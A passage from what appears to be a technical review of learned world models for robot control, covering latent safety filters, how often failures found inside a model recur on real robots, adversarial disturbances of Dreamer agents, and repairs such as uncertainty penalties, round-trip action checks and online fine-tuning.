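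$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \,\le\, q} V(z)$$

q grows with the model's prediction errors, so the filter rarely interferes when the model predicts well and takes over earlier when it doesn't. A cap on q, calibrated on held-out runs, limits how far the search can go into latent states that don't correspond to anything physical. At the start of a run, when few prediction errors have been measured, the filter uses the cap as the value of q.

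This is an uncertainty set like those in robust planning, but its size comes from errors observed during the run. The filter can underestimate the worst case for two reasons. It searches the set by gradient descent, which can miss the minimum. The set also covers only the next state, and V is still computed as if the model were right after that. In the drone example, if a tailwind makes the drone travel 50% farther at every step, it needs 22.5 m to stop instead of 15 m. The filter observes an error of 3 m per step at full speed, so it requires a distance of 18 m, which can still be too little.

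### A slippery road

Cao and Bansal first compared the filters on a Dubins car that had to pass through a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in any recorded drive. LatentSafe, ACoFi and UNISafe all let the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter detected a sharp rise in prediction error when the car entered the zone and steered it away in time.

UNISafe's ensemble disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it. The networks were trained on the same ordinary drives, and their predictions agreed but were no longer correct. Disagreement depends only on the current latent state and the action, and both resembled the training data. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in a driving simulator, where ensemble disagreement was no better than chance at flagging obstacles.

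ACoFi missed the change for a different reason. Its score compares two estimates of the safety value, both from a value function trained in the wrong model. For several steps after the car entered the zone, the newer estimates were no lower than the older ones, so the score stayed at zero. These are single examples chosen to show how each signal can fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

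### Fewer failures or fewer stalls

Cao and Bansal had a simulated arm put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With ordinary model errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. They then changed the length of the model's time step, or fed it images that were two or four steps old. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

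UNISafe had even fewer failures here, but the arm often stalled. The ensemble's predictions repeatedly disagreed, perhaps because contact between objects is hard to predict, and each time the fallback policy took over. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished when the model was wrong. After the filter pulled the arm back, the original policy had to resume from a position it hadn't trained for.

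They argue that failures should count more than stalls, since a broken vase is permanent and a stalled arm can continue later. That is reasonable for an arm on a table, but stopping a car on a motorway can itself be dangerous, so the engineer would have to define some stalls as failures before computing V.

### The 480 hardware runs

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each filter in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how many of the failures each filter prevented.

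| Condition | Cao and Bansal's filter | UNISafe | LatentSafe and ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of run as in training | many | many | many |
| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | many | many | few |
| Images ten steps old | many | at most half as many | at most half as many |

The most informative results come from the test with old images, which were two-thirds of a second late at 15 steps per second. The images still looked ordinary, so the ensemble's members agreed and UNISafe responded too little. But the images didn't match the model's predictions, which made Cao and Bansal's filter more cautious. The fault here was in the sensor data rather than the model's dynamics, but the filter can intervene without determining which is wrong.

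These were also replays, so UNISafe couldn't stall the task as it had in the simulation, and no policy tried to continue after an intervention. Of the hardware tests described here, only the Skittles test counted failures for a policy that could respond to the filter.

### What the guarantees cover

Cao and Bansal prove a limit, which holds with a chosen probability, on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. The guarantee is weak with their hardware settings. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 56% of the steps. Even for an endless run, the limit only falls to 45%.

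Tighter settings would help, but the limit would still apply to prediction errors and not to collisions. A small error beside a wall may do more harm than a large one in open space. The limit is also an average over steps, so it doesn't restrict when the misses occur. A filter that misses the error on 20% of the steps in a 150-step run could miss 30 in a row, which is two seconds. An adversary that could choose when to disturb the robot would place those misses just before an obstacle. A filter could also reach the 20% target without using any information about the robot, by setting an unlimited radius on four steps out of five and a radius of zero on the fifth.

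The cap on the radius also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. The filter itself can break this condition. If it makes the drone brake hard, and the drone never did so in the calibration flights, the model has to predict a manoeuvre for which nobody has measured its errors. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this problem, and say that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. If the first large error comes from a gust that blows the drone into the wall, the filter has no time to adjust.

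A safety filter can also rely on a value that its calibration doesn't cover. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, and uses conformal prediction to set the limit on how similar the robot's view may become to that picture. But the filter applies this limit to its learned safety value, where conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't hold, so Agrawal and colleagues have to assume that the value's errors are small.

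### A correct guarantee that hides a blind spot

One can instead calibrate the filter's actual decisions on recorded actions that led to a collision. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) does this for a simulated ball in a maze. The images showed a randomly placed block, but the world model's latent state didn't retain it. Mootz and colleagues set each filter to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions, those that would end in contact with a wall or the block. They compared a filter that reads the planner's latent state with two alternatives. In one, they also trained the world model to predict hazards. In the other, they gave the filter its own encoder, trained only for safety.

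| What the filter reads | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Latent state also trained on hazards | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% limit to within sampling error, but the first filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards came from walls, which this filter handled well, so the overall rate hid its failure with the block. It also made the same decision for both scenes in each of 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position, even though the action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

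No threshold can fix this, because two situations with the same latent state get the same decision, even if only one is safe. A strict limit on accepted hazards therefore makes the filter refuse many safe actions. A filter based on prediction error would have the same problem. If the encoder discards information about the block, the predicted and inferred latent states can agree perfectly while the ball hits the block.

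The 2% limit also applies only to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner may find actions that the filter wrongly accepts. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planned actions for future work, but they did run a planner with each filter. Without a filter, 48% of 150 episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. This fell to 4% with the filter on the planner's latent state and 7% with the filter on the separate encoder. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while the filter on its latent state often stopped it before it reached the goal.

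## Do failures found inside a learned model also occur outside it?

An adversary inside a learned model predicts failures, such as a robot dropping a cup that stands 1 cm further to the left. That prediction is useful only if the real robot would also drop the cup. The model must also reproduce the robot's other real failures, because the adversary can't find a failure that the model never produces.

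### Two rates

Suppose an engineer runs the same situations in the model and in the true environment, and counts how many fail in the model, in the true environment, and in both. Two rates then describe how useful the model is to an adversary:

$$\text{recurrence rate} = \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{model}}} \qquad\qquad \text{reproduction rate} = \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{true}}}$$

The recurrence rate is the share of the model's failures that also occur in the true environment, and false threats lower it. The reproduction rate is the share of the true environment's failures that also occur in the model, and missed threats lower it.

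Most studies compare only success rates, which can match even when the failures occur in different situations. If 200 of 1,000 situations fail in the true environment and 200 fail in the model, the success rate is 80% in both. But if only 100 situations fail in both, only half of the failures found in the model also occur in the true environment, and the model reproduces only half of the true environment's failures.

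A mismatch in success rates is more informative. The share of true failures that the model reproduces can't exceed N_model/N_true, the number of failures in the model divided by the number in the true environment. So if a policy fails 40% of the time in the true environment but 10% of the time in the model, the model reproduces at most a quarter of the true failures. If the policy fails more often in the model, some of those failures must be false.

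The recurrence rate also depends on how the situations are chosen. An adversary searches for the lowest predicted score, so it tends to pick situations where the model's prediction is too low, just as a planner tends to pick plans whose predicted score is too high. The failures it finds will therefore usually recur in the true environment less often than failures from ordinary runs of the same model.

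### A missed grasp shown as a success

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with recordings of real robots and human hands. Each model received the opening camera images and the recorded actions, and generated a video of what would follow. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts in human-controlled episodes failed.

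In one example, the gripper missed the fruit, but the model showed it picking the fruit up. The model also showed some successes as failures. In another example, it showed one drawer still open when the robot had closed them all.

All the models predicted the robot's arm much better than the objects it handled. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely predicted positions matched the recording, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm's movement follows almost directly from the actions the model receives, but the fruit's movement depends on whether the fingers have gripped it. An adversary looking for dropped objects therefore relies on the least accurate part of the prediction.

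The predictions also got worse over time. The table shows scores for the five models tested on the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot. The overall score is the average of the outcome score, a score for positions, and a score for the appearance of the arm and objects. Full episodes last about two minutes.

| World model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, full episode |
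|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on an earlier AgiBot robot. On a different robot, its lead over the next best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

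The outcome score is the share of correct statements, such as "the banana is on the table", averaged over successful and failed attempts, so it is not a reproduction rate. Some statements are about objects the robot didn't touch. In a scene with three fruits, a model that is wrong about the one the robot tried to grasp can still score 67 by leaving the other two in place. The score therefore probably overstates how well the models predict the result of a grasp.

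### Why a bias towards success hides failures from the adversary

Suppose that moving a cup by 1 cm makes a robot miss it 80% of the time, but the learned model predicts a miss only 5% of the time. Bumping the robot's arm causes failure 20% of the time, and the model predicts 30%. An adversary that uses the model to choose between the two will bump the arm and report a worst-case failure rate of 30%, when the true worst case is 80%. Searching longer won't help, because the model rarely predicts a miss when the cup moves. An agent that trains against this adversary will get better at withstanding bumps but get little practice at correcting its grasp.

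Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias on a real robot arm. They adapted Ctrl-World to their scene using only successful demonstrations of moving a cup. Then they altered the demonstrated actions, for example by releasing the cup too early, and ran them on the arm to see which ones failed. For 65 of 71 failures, the model's predicted final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. By that measure, the model reproduced only 8% of the failures.

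The measure probably exaggerates the bias. On a separate set of 15 failures, it classed 13 of the model's predictions as successes, but by majority vote, three people who watched the videos classed only 8 as successes. By their judgement, the model reproduced about half of the failures.

The training data help to explain the bias. A demonstration usually shows only one action in each situation. Let x be the situation, a the action and π(x) the action that the demonstrator took. For any predictor f(x, a), Xu and colleagues point out that

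$$h(x) = f\bigl(x, \pi(x)\bigr)$$

fits the recorded outcomes equally well while ignoring the action altogether. So the recordings don't force the model to learn what would happen after a different action. If they all end in success, a model that always predicts success fits them perfectly.

This argument doesn't prove that training will produce such a model. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. But that failure may be relatively easy to predict because, unlike a slipping grip, it is visible in the arm's movement alone.

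Xu and colleagues also tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts a value for a sequence of actions as well as future images. They used LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups, and again altered successful demonstrations. If a value of 0.5 or less counts as a predicted failure, their figures imply both rates, with the simulator as the true environment:

| Task group | Reproduction rate | Recurrence rate | Share of all sequences that failed |
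|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 21% | 22% | 29% |
| Spatial | 34% | 44% | 45% |
| Object | 45% | 30% | 35% |
| LIBERO-10 | 97% | 51% | 52% |

In every group, a sequence predicted to fail was no more likely to actually fail than one picked at random. On LIBERO-10, the model reproduced almost every failure, but only because it predicted failure for nearly every sequence, so a high reproduction rate is of little use without a good recurrence rate. The values ranked successes above failures about as often as chance would, so changing the threshold wouldn't help much, and an adversary that relied on the values would do no better than guessing.

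### When a policy reacts to the generated images

In *WorldOracle*, the actions are fixed in advance. If a policy instead chooses its actions from the generated images, a wrong image can change all its later actions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models this way in *WorldFailBench*. Their main results cover five policies on twenty tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They also reran the policies in the simulator itself to see how much the results vary by chance.

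In some learned models, policies failed at a different part of the task than they did outside the model. When the policy FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size, it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed to place it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. DreamDojo may have completed grasps that the policy would have missed, so the policy more often reached the placing step and failed there. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve placing when the main problem was grasping.

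The most relevant test for an adversary used 60 pairs of scenes that differed only in an object's position, orientation or size, and in which a policy's true success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The best world model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, while reruns of the simulator did so in at least 95%. For example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° lowered one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. An adversary using any of the four models that predicted a rise would have chosen −60°, the angle at which the policy always succeeds.

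In 95% of the comparisons between a model and a pair of scenes, the model understated the true change. That figure probably exaggerates the bias, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with large true changes, which left the models little room to overstate them. The test also reveals only missed threats, because a pair wouldn't have qualified if success fell sharply in the model but not in the simulator.

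### Generated video compared with real trials

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared generated video with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The researchers fine-tuned Veo, a video generator, to predict what the robot's four cameras would see. They then ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, both in this model and on the robots. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

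In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. The researchers also edited the opening image to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to handle, then rebuilt these scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, this could easily be due to chance.

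The absolute success rates matched less well. The model predicted lower success than the robots achieved, in both familiar and altered scenes, so some of its failures must have been false. Some may have occurred because the video broke down, for example when a new object suddenly appeared during a grasp. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a scoring guide that separates such breakdowns from the policy's own failures. This is especially important with an adversary, which could otherwise lower the score by breaking the video without exposing any weakness in the policy.

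Other world models make the opposite error. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made the policies look more alike than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar bias in a baseline model across 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy in a simulator. The line that best fitted the results was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087$$

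On this line, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 9% of the time. The bias came from failed grasps that the model showed as completed.

A model that only ranks policies correctly may be good enough to choose the best of eight, but not to decide whether that policy is safe to deploy.

Choromanski and colleagues also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes that contained hazards and running the policy in them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

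These examples show that failures found in a learned model can recur on a real robot, but they don't give a recurrence rate. The reproduction rate would be even harder to measure, because it requires a sample of real unsafe behaviour to compare with the model, and the model is used to avoid such behaviour. Both examples also depend mainly on where the policy moves the arm, so they don't show that the model would predict a sharp object slipping out of the gripper.

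### Disturbing the agent from outside

Researchers can avoid having to ask whether a model's failures also occur in the true environment by measuring every failure there. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARB4WM* with four Dreamer-family agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate from predicted latent states. They made small changes to the camera images the agents received on twenty simulated tasks, and recorded the scores the agents actually obtained. They designed each kind of change to disrupt a different quantity inside the agent.

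For each target, the table shows the number of agent and task combinations, out of 80, in which that target led to the largest loss. It also gives scores for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, on MetaWorld and DeepMind Control Suite tasks. These scores are averages over disturbances of different sizes, and the highest possible score is 1.

| Target of the disturbance | Largest loss (of 80) | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite |
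|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 32 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Policy: make actions more random | 28 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Policy: change the actions | 12 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Latent state | 4 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Agreement between predicted and observed latent states | 4 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| None (random noise) | – | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Disturbances aimed at the latent dynamics were rarely the most harmful, but they did far more damage than random noise. Disturbances aimed at the value estimate probably work by making the agent's latent state resemble a bad situation, to which the policy responds with unsuitable actions. This would explain why they work even though a Dreamer agent uses its value estimate during training and not when it chooses an action.

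Disturbances designed to lower the predicted value also lowered the real score here, which is encouraging for adversaries such as RAMBO's that have the same aim. However, these agents had already mastered the tasks, so their value estimates were presumably good. The values from Cosmos Policy, which didn't distinguish failures from successes, would be a much poorer guide.

The timing of the disturbances also mattered. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.58 when Zhang and colleagues disturbed every image, 0.75 when they disturbed only the first half of each run, and 0.81 when they disturbed only the second half. They attribute the difference to the agent's memory, since a wrong latent state affects later ones. An early mistake also leaves more time to lose reward, even for an agent without memory. When they disturbed only every fourth image, the agent averaged 0.94, so three undisturbed images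 were usually enough for it to recover.

A weak search for disturbances makes an agent look more robust than it is, just as a weak worst-case search does inside a model. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of disturbance and its settings, using the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. On 46 simulated tasks, the disturbances it found reduced DreamerV3's reward roughly twice as much as those found by the baseline searches.

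## Which repairs make results in the model carry over?

A planner that exploits its learned model has nothing else to check its plans against. An engineer can add a check by training several networks and penalising plans on which their predictions differ, or by working backwards from a plan's predicted results to see whether the planned actions could have produced them. Both checks use only the recordings that the model was trained on. A third option is to collect new information from the environment or from people and retrain the model.

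### Charging the agent for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action. The proof that this works starts from an exact formula for how much the model overstates a policy's value. At each step that the policy takes in the model, compare the true value of the next state the model predicts with that of the next state that would really follow. The overstatement is the discounted sum of these differences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no difference can exceed the total variation error divided by 1−γ. So if u is never smaller than the error, and λ = γ/(1−γ), the penalties at least cancel the overstatement:

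$$J(\pi; \widehat{P}, \tilde r) \;\le\; J(\pi; P)$$

This holds for every policy, so the agent maximises a lower bound on its true score. However, with γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 per step, which is nearly all the available reward.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. They call a state and action "known" if they can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α. Any other step sends the agent to an extra state, HALT, which it can never leave:

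$$\widehat{P}_p(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ for } s' = \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \widehat{P}(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In HALT, the agent receives −κ at every step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1, and the model has the right starting states, a policy's score in this pessimistic model exceeds its true score by at most 2γα/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, scores range from −100 to 100, and this bound is about 2 for α = 0.0001 and 198 for α = 0.01.

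Caution can also lower the agent's score. If the best policy first takes an unknown step at time T, an agent that avoids the step can lose up to γ^T of the full range of scores. With γ = 0.99, that is 61% for T = 50 and less than 1% for T = 500. Yu and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer a gradual penalty, which lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that engineers can also combine the two approaches.

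Both proofs need an upper limit on the model's error, which nobody can compute without knowing the true dynamics. In practice, MOPO uses the variance its networks predict. MOReL, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, treats a step as unknown if an ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. These are reasonable substitutes, but the proofs don't cover them. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the agent receives no penalty for exploiting it.

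Either method also deliberately creates false threats. As in the example with two routes, these can make a drone choose a fragile route over a safe one. Here, that can happen because the recordings don't cover the safe route.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

In experiments with learned models, Lutter and colleagues had the planner average each plan's reward over five networks. This doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task compared with a single network of the same deterministic type, and added up to 20% on three other tasks. Using more than five networks added little. But the planner still found plans in which the humanoid floated and the ball passed through the cup. The networks predicted the collision between ball and cup for action sequences that the planner hadn't chosen, and missed it only for those its search found. Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are "not sufficient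 to prevent model exploitation". They didn't penalise disagreement between the networks, so this isn't a direct test of MOPO or MOReL.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested the assumption behind the penalty, that disagreement grows when predictions go wrong. They trained Dreamer-style world models five times on each of four simulated tasks and measured disagreement among five networks that predict the next latent state. For each run, they picked the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. They used the model to predict 50 steps from each, then executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions.

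When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states. The error in the predicted positions kept growing in both groups. Berger and colleagues explain this by an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards latent states that are common in its training data. The networks agree on what happens next from those states, even though the real body is in a different state. In their comparison, an ensemble that predicted physical measurements instead of latent states also made unstable predictions, but its disagreement stayed high and so still indicated that the predictions were unreliable.

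The evidence for the attractor is mostly visual, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation. The growing gap between error and disagreement is a firmer result. They also found that imagined runs systematically overestimated the reward, probably because the familiar states came from an agent that already performed well.

Suppose a gust tips a drone to 60 degrees and the model predicts that it is level again one step later. Only that step looks doubtful. With a gradual penalty, the agent is penalized for one step and then receives the normal reward for level flight, while the real drone falls. MOReL's cut-off would end the imagined run at the doubtful step if the disagreement exceeded the threshold, so it should be less vulnerable to this error. The safety filter UNISafe has the same advantage because it counts a single flagged step as a failure. Berger and colleagues didn't test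 any of these methods.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a different repair, the round-trip check. A world model predicts a state from actions, and they train a small second network, g, to infer the actions from two consecutive latent states. During planning, g infers actions from the model's predicted states, and the planner penalizes any mismatch with the actions in the plan.

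The world models that they study predict one latent state for each block of five actions. Many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state, as when an agent goes left and then up instead of up and then left. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. If s(a_t) is that sum for block t, and H is the number of blocks, the mismatch r and the new cost are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \bigl\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad c_{\text{new}}(a) = c_{\text{predicted}}(a) + w\, r(a)$$

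where the weight w is a constant, β, times the standard deviation of the current candidates' predicted costs, divided by the standard deviation of their mismatches. This keeps the penalty in proportion to the predicted costs.

For example, in a simplified version of the Wall task where the training data contained wrong position labels, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the model predicts one. A plan whose actions add up to 10 therefore has a predicted movement of 10 and a true movement of 20. If g has learned from the images that a movement of 10 takes actions adding up to 5, it infers 5 from the predicted movement, and the check penalizes the plan for the difference between 10 and 5. The check doesn't have to detect every bad plan, as long as it penalizes bad plans more than good ones by enough to outweigh the advantage the model's error gives them.

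Wall is also best for comparing repairs, because Tian and colleagues tried several on the same 148 problems. The table shows how often CEM's plan succeeded without replanning.

| Repair | Added information | Success | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 52% |
| Clip actions to the recorded range | limits of the recorded actions | 0.52 | 37% |
| Stop the search early | results on separate problems | 0.56 | – |
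| Penalise ensemble disagreement | four retrained models | 0.61 | – |
| Read back single actions | reverse network | 0.64 | – |
| Round-trip check | reverse network | 0.76 | 10% |
| Correct the labels using the simulator | true positions | 0.82 | 5% |
| Correct the labels using the images | positions visible in the recordings | 0.85 | 3% |

Fine-tuning on the corrected labels worked best. The gain came from the labels rather than the extra training, since the same fine-tuning with the original labels reached only 0.42 on 50 problems. The version that reads positions from the images needed no new runs of the agent, because the recordings already contained the missing information. But correcting the labels requires someone to discover the error first. The round-trip check came close without that knowledge, scoring 0.76 against the corrected model's 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance.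 The ensemble penalty also helped a good deal, even though one would expect networks trained on the same wrong labels to share the error.

With replanning, the check barely changed success on Wall (0.88 without it and 0.89 with it), where a second plan usually repaired the first. On Cube it raised success from 0.70 to 0.81. Inferring single actions, as an earlier method called ACID does, lowered success on Wall with replanning to 0.76. Two states don't determine the single actions between them. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to infer them did no better than guessing their average, so it penalized good plans as well as bad ones.

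### Planners that the check makes worse

The next table gives results without replanning for all thirteen combinations of task, world model and planner. The adversarial rates are those without the check.

| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
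| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Push-T | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
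| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped the seven planners with the highest adversarial rates and lowered the success of five of the other six. Some of these losses are small enough to be chance, such as the drop of four problems out of 50 on PointMaze, but the loss on Push-T with JEPA-WM is larger. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems and using the check only if the rate is high. Measuring the rate requires executing plans in the true environment after every iteration, which is easy in a simulator but slow and possibly dangerous on a robot.

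The check also suits some tasks better than others. On Wall and TwoRoom, the sum of the actions nearly determines where the agent goes. On Reacher, the actions are joint torques, and their effects depend on how the arm is already moving. The check gained only four percentage points there, although CEM had a high adversarial rate.

### Whether a longer search defeats the check

Once the mismatch is part of the cost, the planner minimises it too, so it can search out plans that both networks get wrong. The evidence is mixed. After 20 iterations of CEM on Wall, 80% of a predicted difference in cost between two candidates was real with the check, compared with 44% without it. But when Tian and colleagues extended the search from 30 to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. On Cube it rose from 0.79 to 0.82, and on TwoRoom it hardly changed.

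So on the task with the worst model error, a longer search partly undid the repair, though CEM still did far better than its 0.28 without the check. Tian and colleagues tested only sampling planners. A gradient-based planner might defeat the check sooner, because it could follow the gradient through both the reverse network and the model.

*MEND* (2026) repairs the prediction instead of changing the plan's cost. Its latent state is a grid in which each cell describes a patch of the image. A detector scores each prediction, and the method moves only the suspicious cells towards values that real scenes produce. This could help when an object dissolves halfway through a prediction. It would probably do little for the adversarial plans on Wall, where the predicted final states already resembled real ones. Making a prediction look more realistic also doesn't correct the agent's position if the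 model has predicted the wrong room.

### Returning to the environment

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compares two repairs that fine-tune DINO-WM, one that obtains new data and one that only alters the old data.

In online world modelling, a gradient-based planner makes a plan in the model, and the simulator executes it. The model is then trained on the states the simulator produces, and the process repeats with the updated model. Each plan that exploits an error in the model therefore produces the data needed to correct it.

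In adversarial world modelling, nothing returns to the simulator. For each recorded step, an adversary makes small changes to the latent state and the action so as to increase the model's prediction error. The model then trains to predict the original next state from the altered inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ \max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a}\ \bigl\lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \bigr\rVert^2\ \right]$$

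where f_θ is the model and δ_z and δ_a are the changes, each limited in size. The label is slightly false, since a different action usually leads to a slightly different state. Training on it makes the model's predictions vary more smoothly, which removes some of the poor local minima in which gradient-based planners get stuck. It adds no facts about what happens elsewhere.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the gradient-based planner Adam and for CEM. All the rates are multiples of two, which suggests 50 problems per entry, so small differences mean little.

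| Task | Planner | Replanning | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Adam | no | 54 | 52 | 82 |
| Push-T | CEM | no | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| PointMaze | Adam | no | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| PointMaze | CEM | no | 90 | 62 | 88 |
| Wall | Adam | no | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Wall | CEM | no | 32 | 54 | 30 |
| Push-T | Adam | yes | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| Push-T | CEM | yes | 92 | 92 | 92 |
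| PointMaze | Adam | yes | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| PointMaze | CEM | yes | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Wall | Adam | yes | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| Wall | CEM | yes | 82 | 90 | 94 |

(For CEM on Wall without replanning, the paper's own table lists 74 for the original model, the figure that the model's developers had reported. The researchers could reproduce only 32, which is the fairer comparison.)

Surprisingly, Adam did better in every row with the model that had received no new data. This suggests that many of its failures came from the search getting stuck, which smoother predictions can fix. CEM showed the reverse pattern on Wall without replanning, where the training labels are known to be wrong. Correct states from the simulator raised its success from 32% to 54%, while smoothing had no effect. This fits the idea that a model that has learned something false can only be corrected with new information, though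 it is only one comparison.

CEM dropped from 90% to 62% on PointMaze after the model was fine-tuned on online data, possibly because the data didn't cover the errors that CEM finds. The data came from only 500 plans, all made by a gradient-based planner. If a robot will use several planners, the fine-tuning data probably needs to include plans from each.

The online method also needs an environment where running bad plans is harmless. In the simulator, a plan that drives into a wall wastes only a little time, but on a physical robot, the plans that exploit the model most are the ones operators would least want to run.

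### Collecting data where the model is likely to be wrong

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that world models go wrong mainly where they have little data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and held back ten more. They call predictions hallucinations when they look realistic but differ from what would really happen. In one kind, the encoder redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. In another, the predicted future hardly depends on the actions. In a third, impossible events appear as the prediction goes on, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

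They propose three warning signals that need only one model. The simplest decodes a predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the result has moved:

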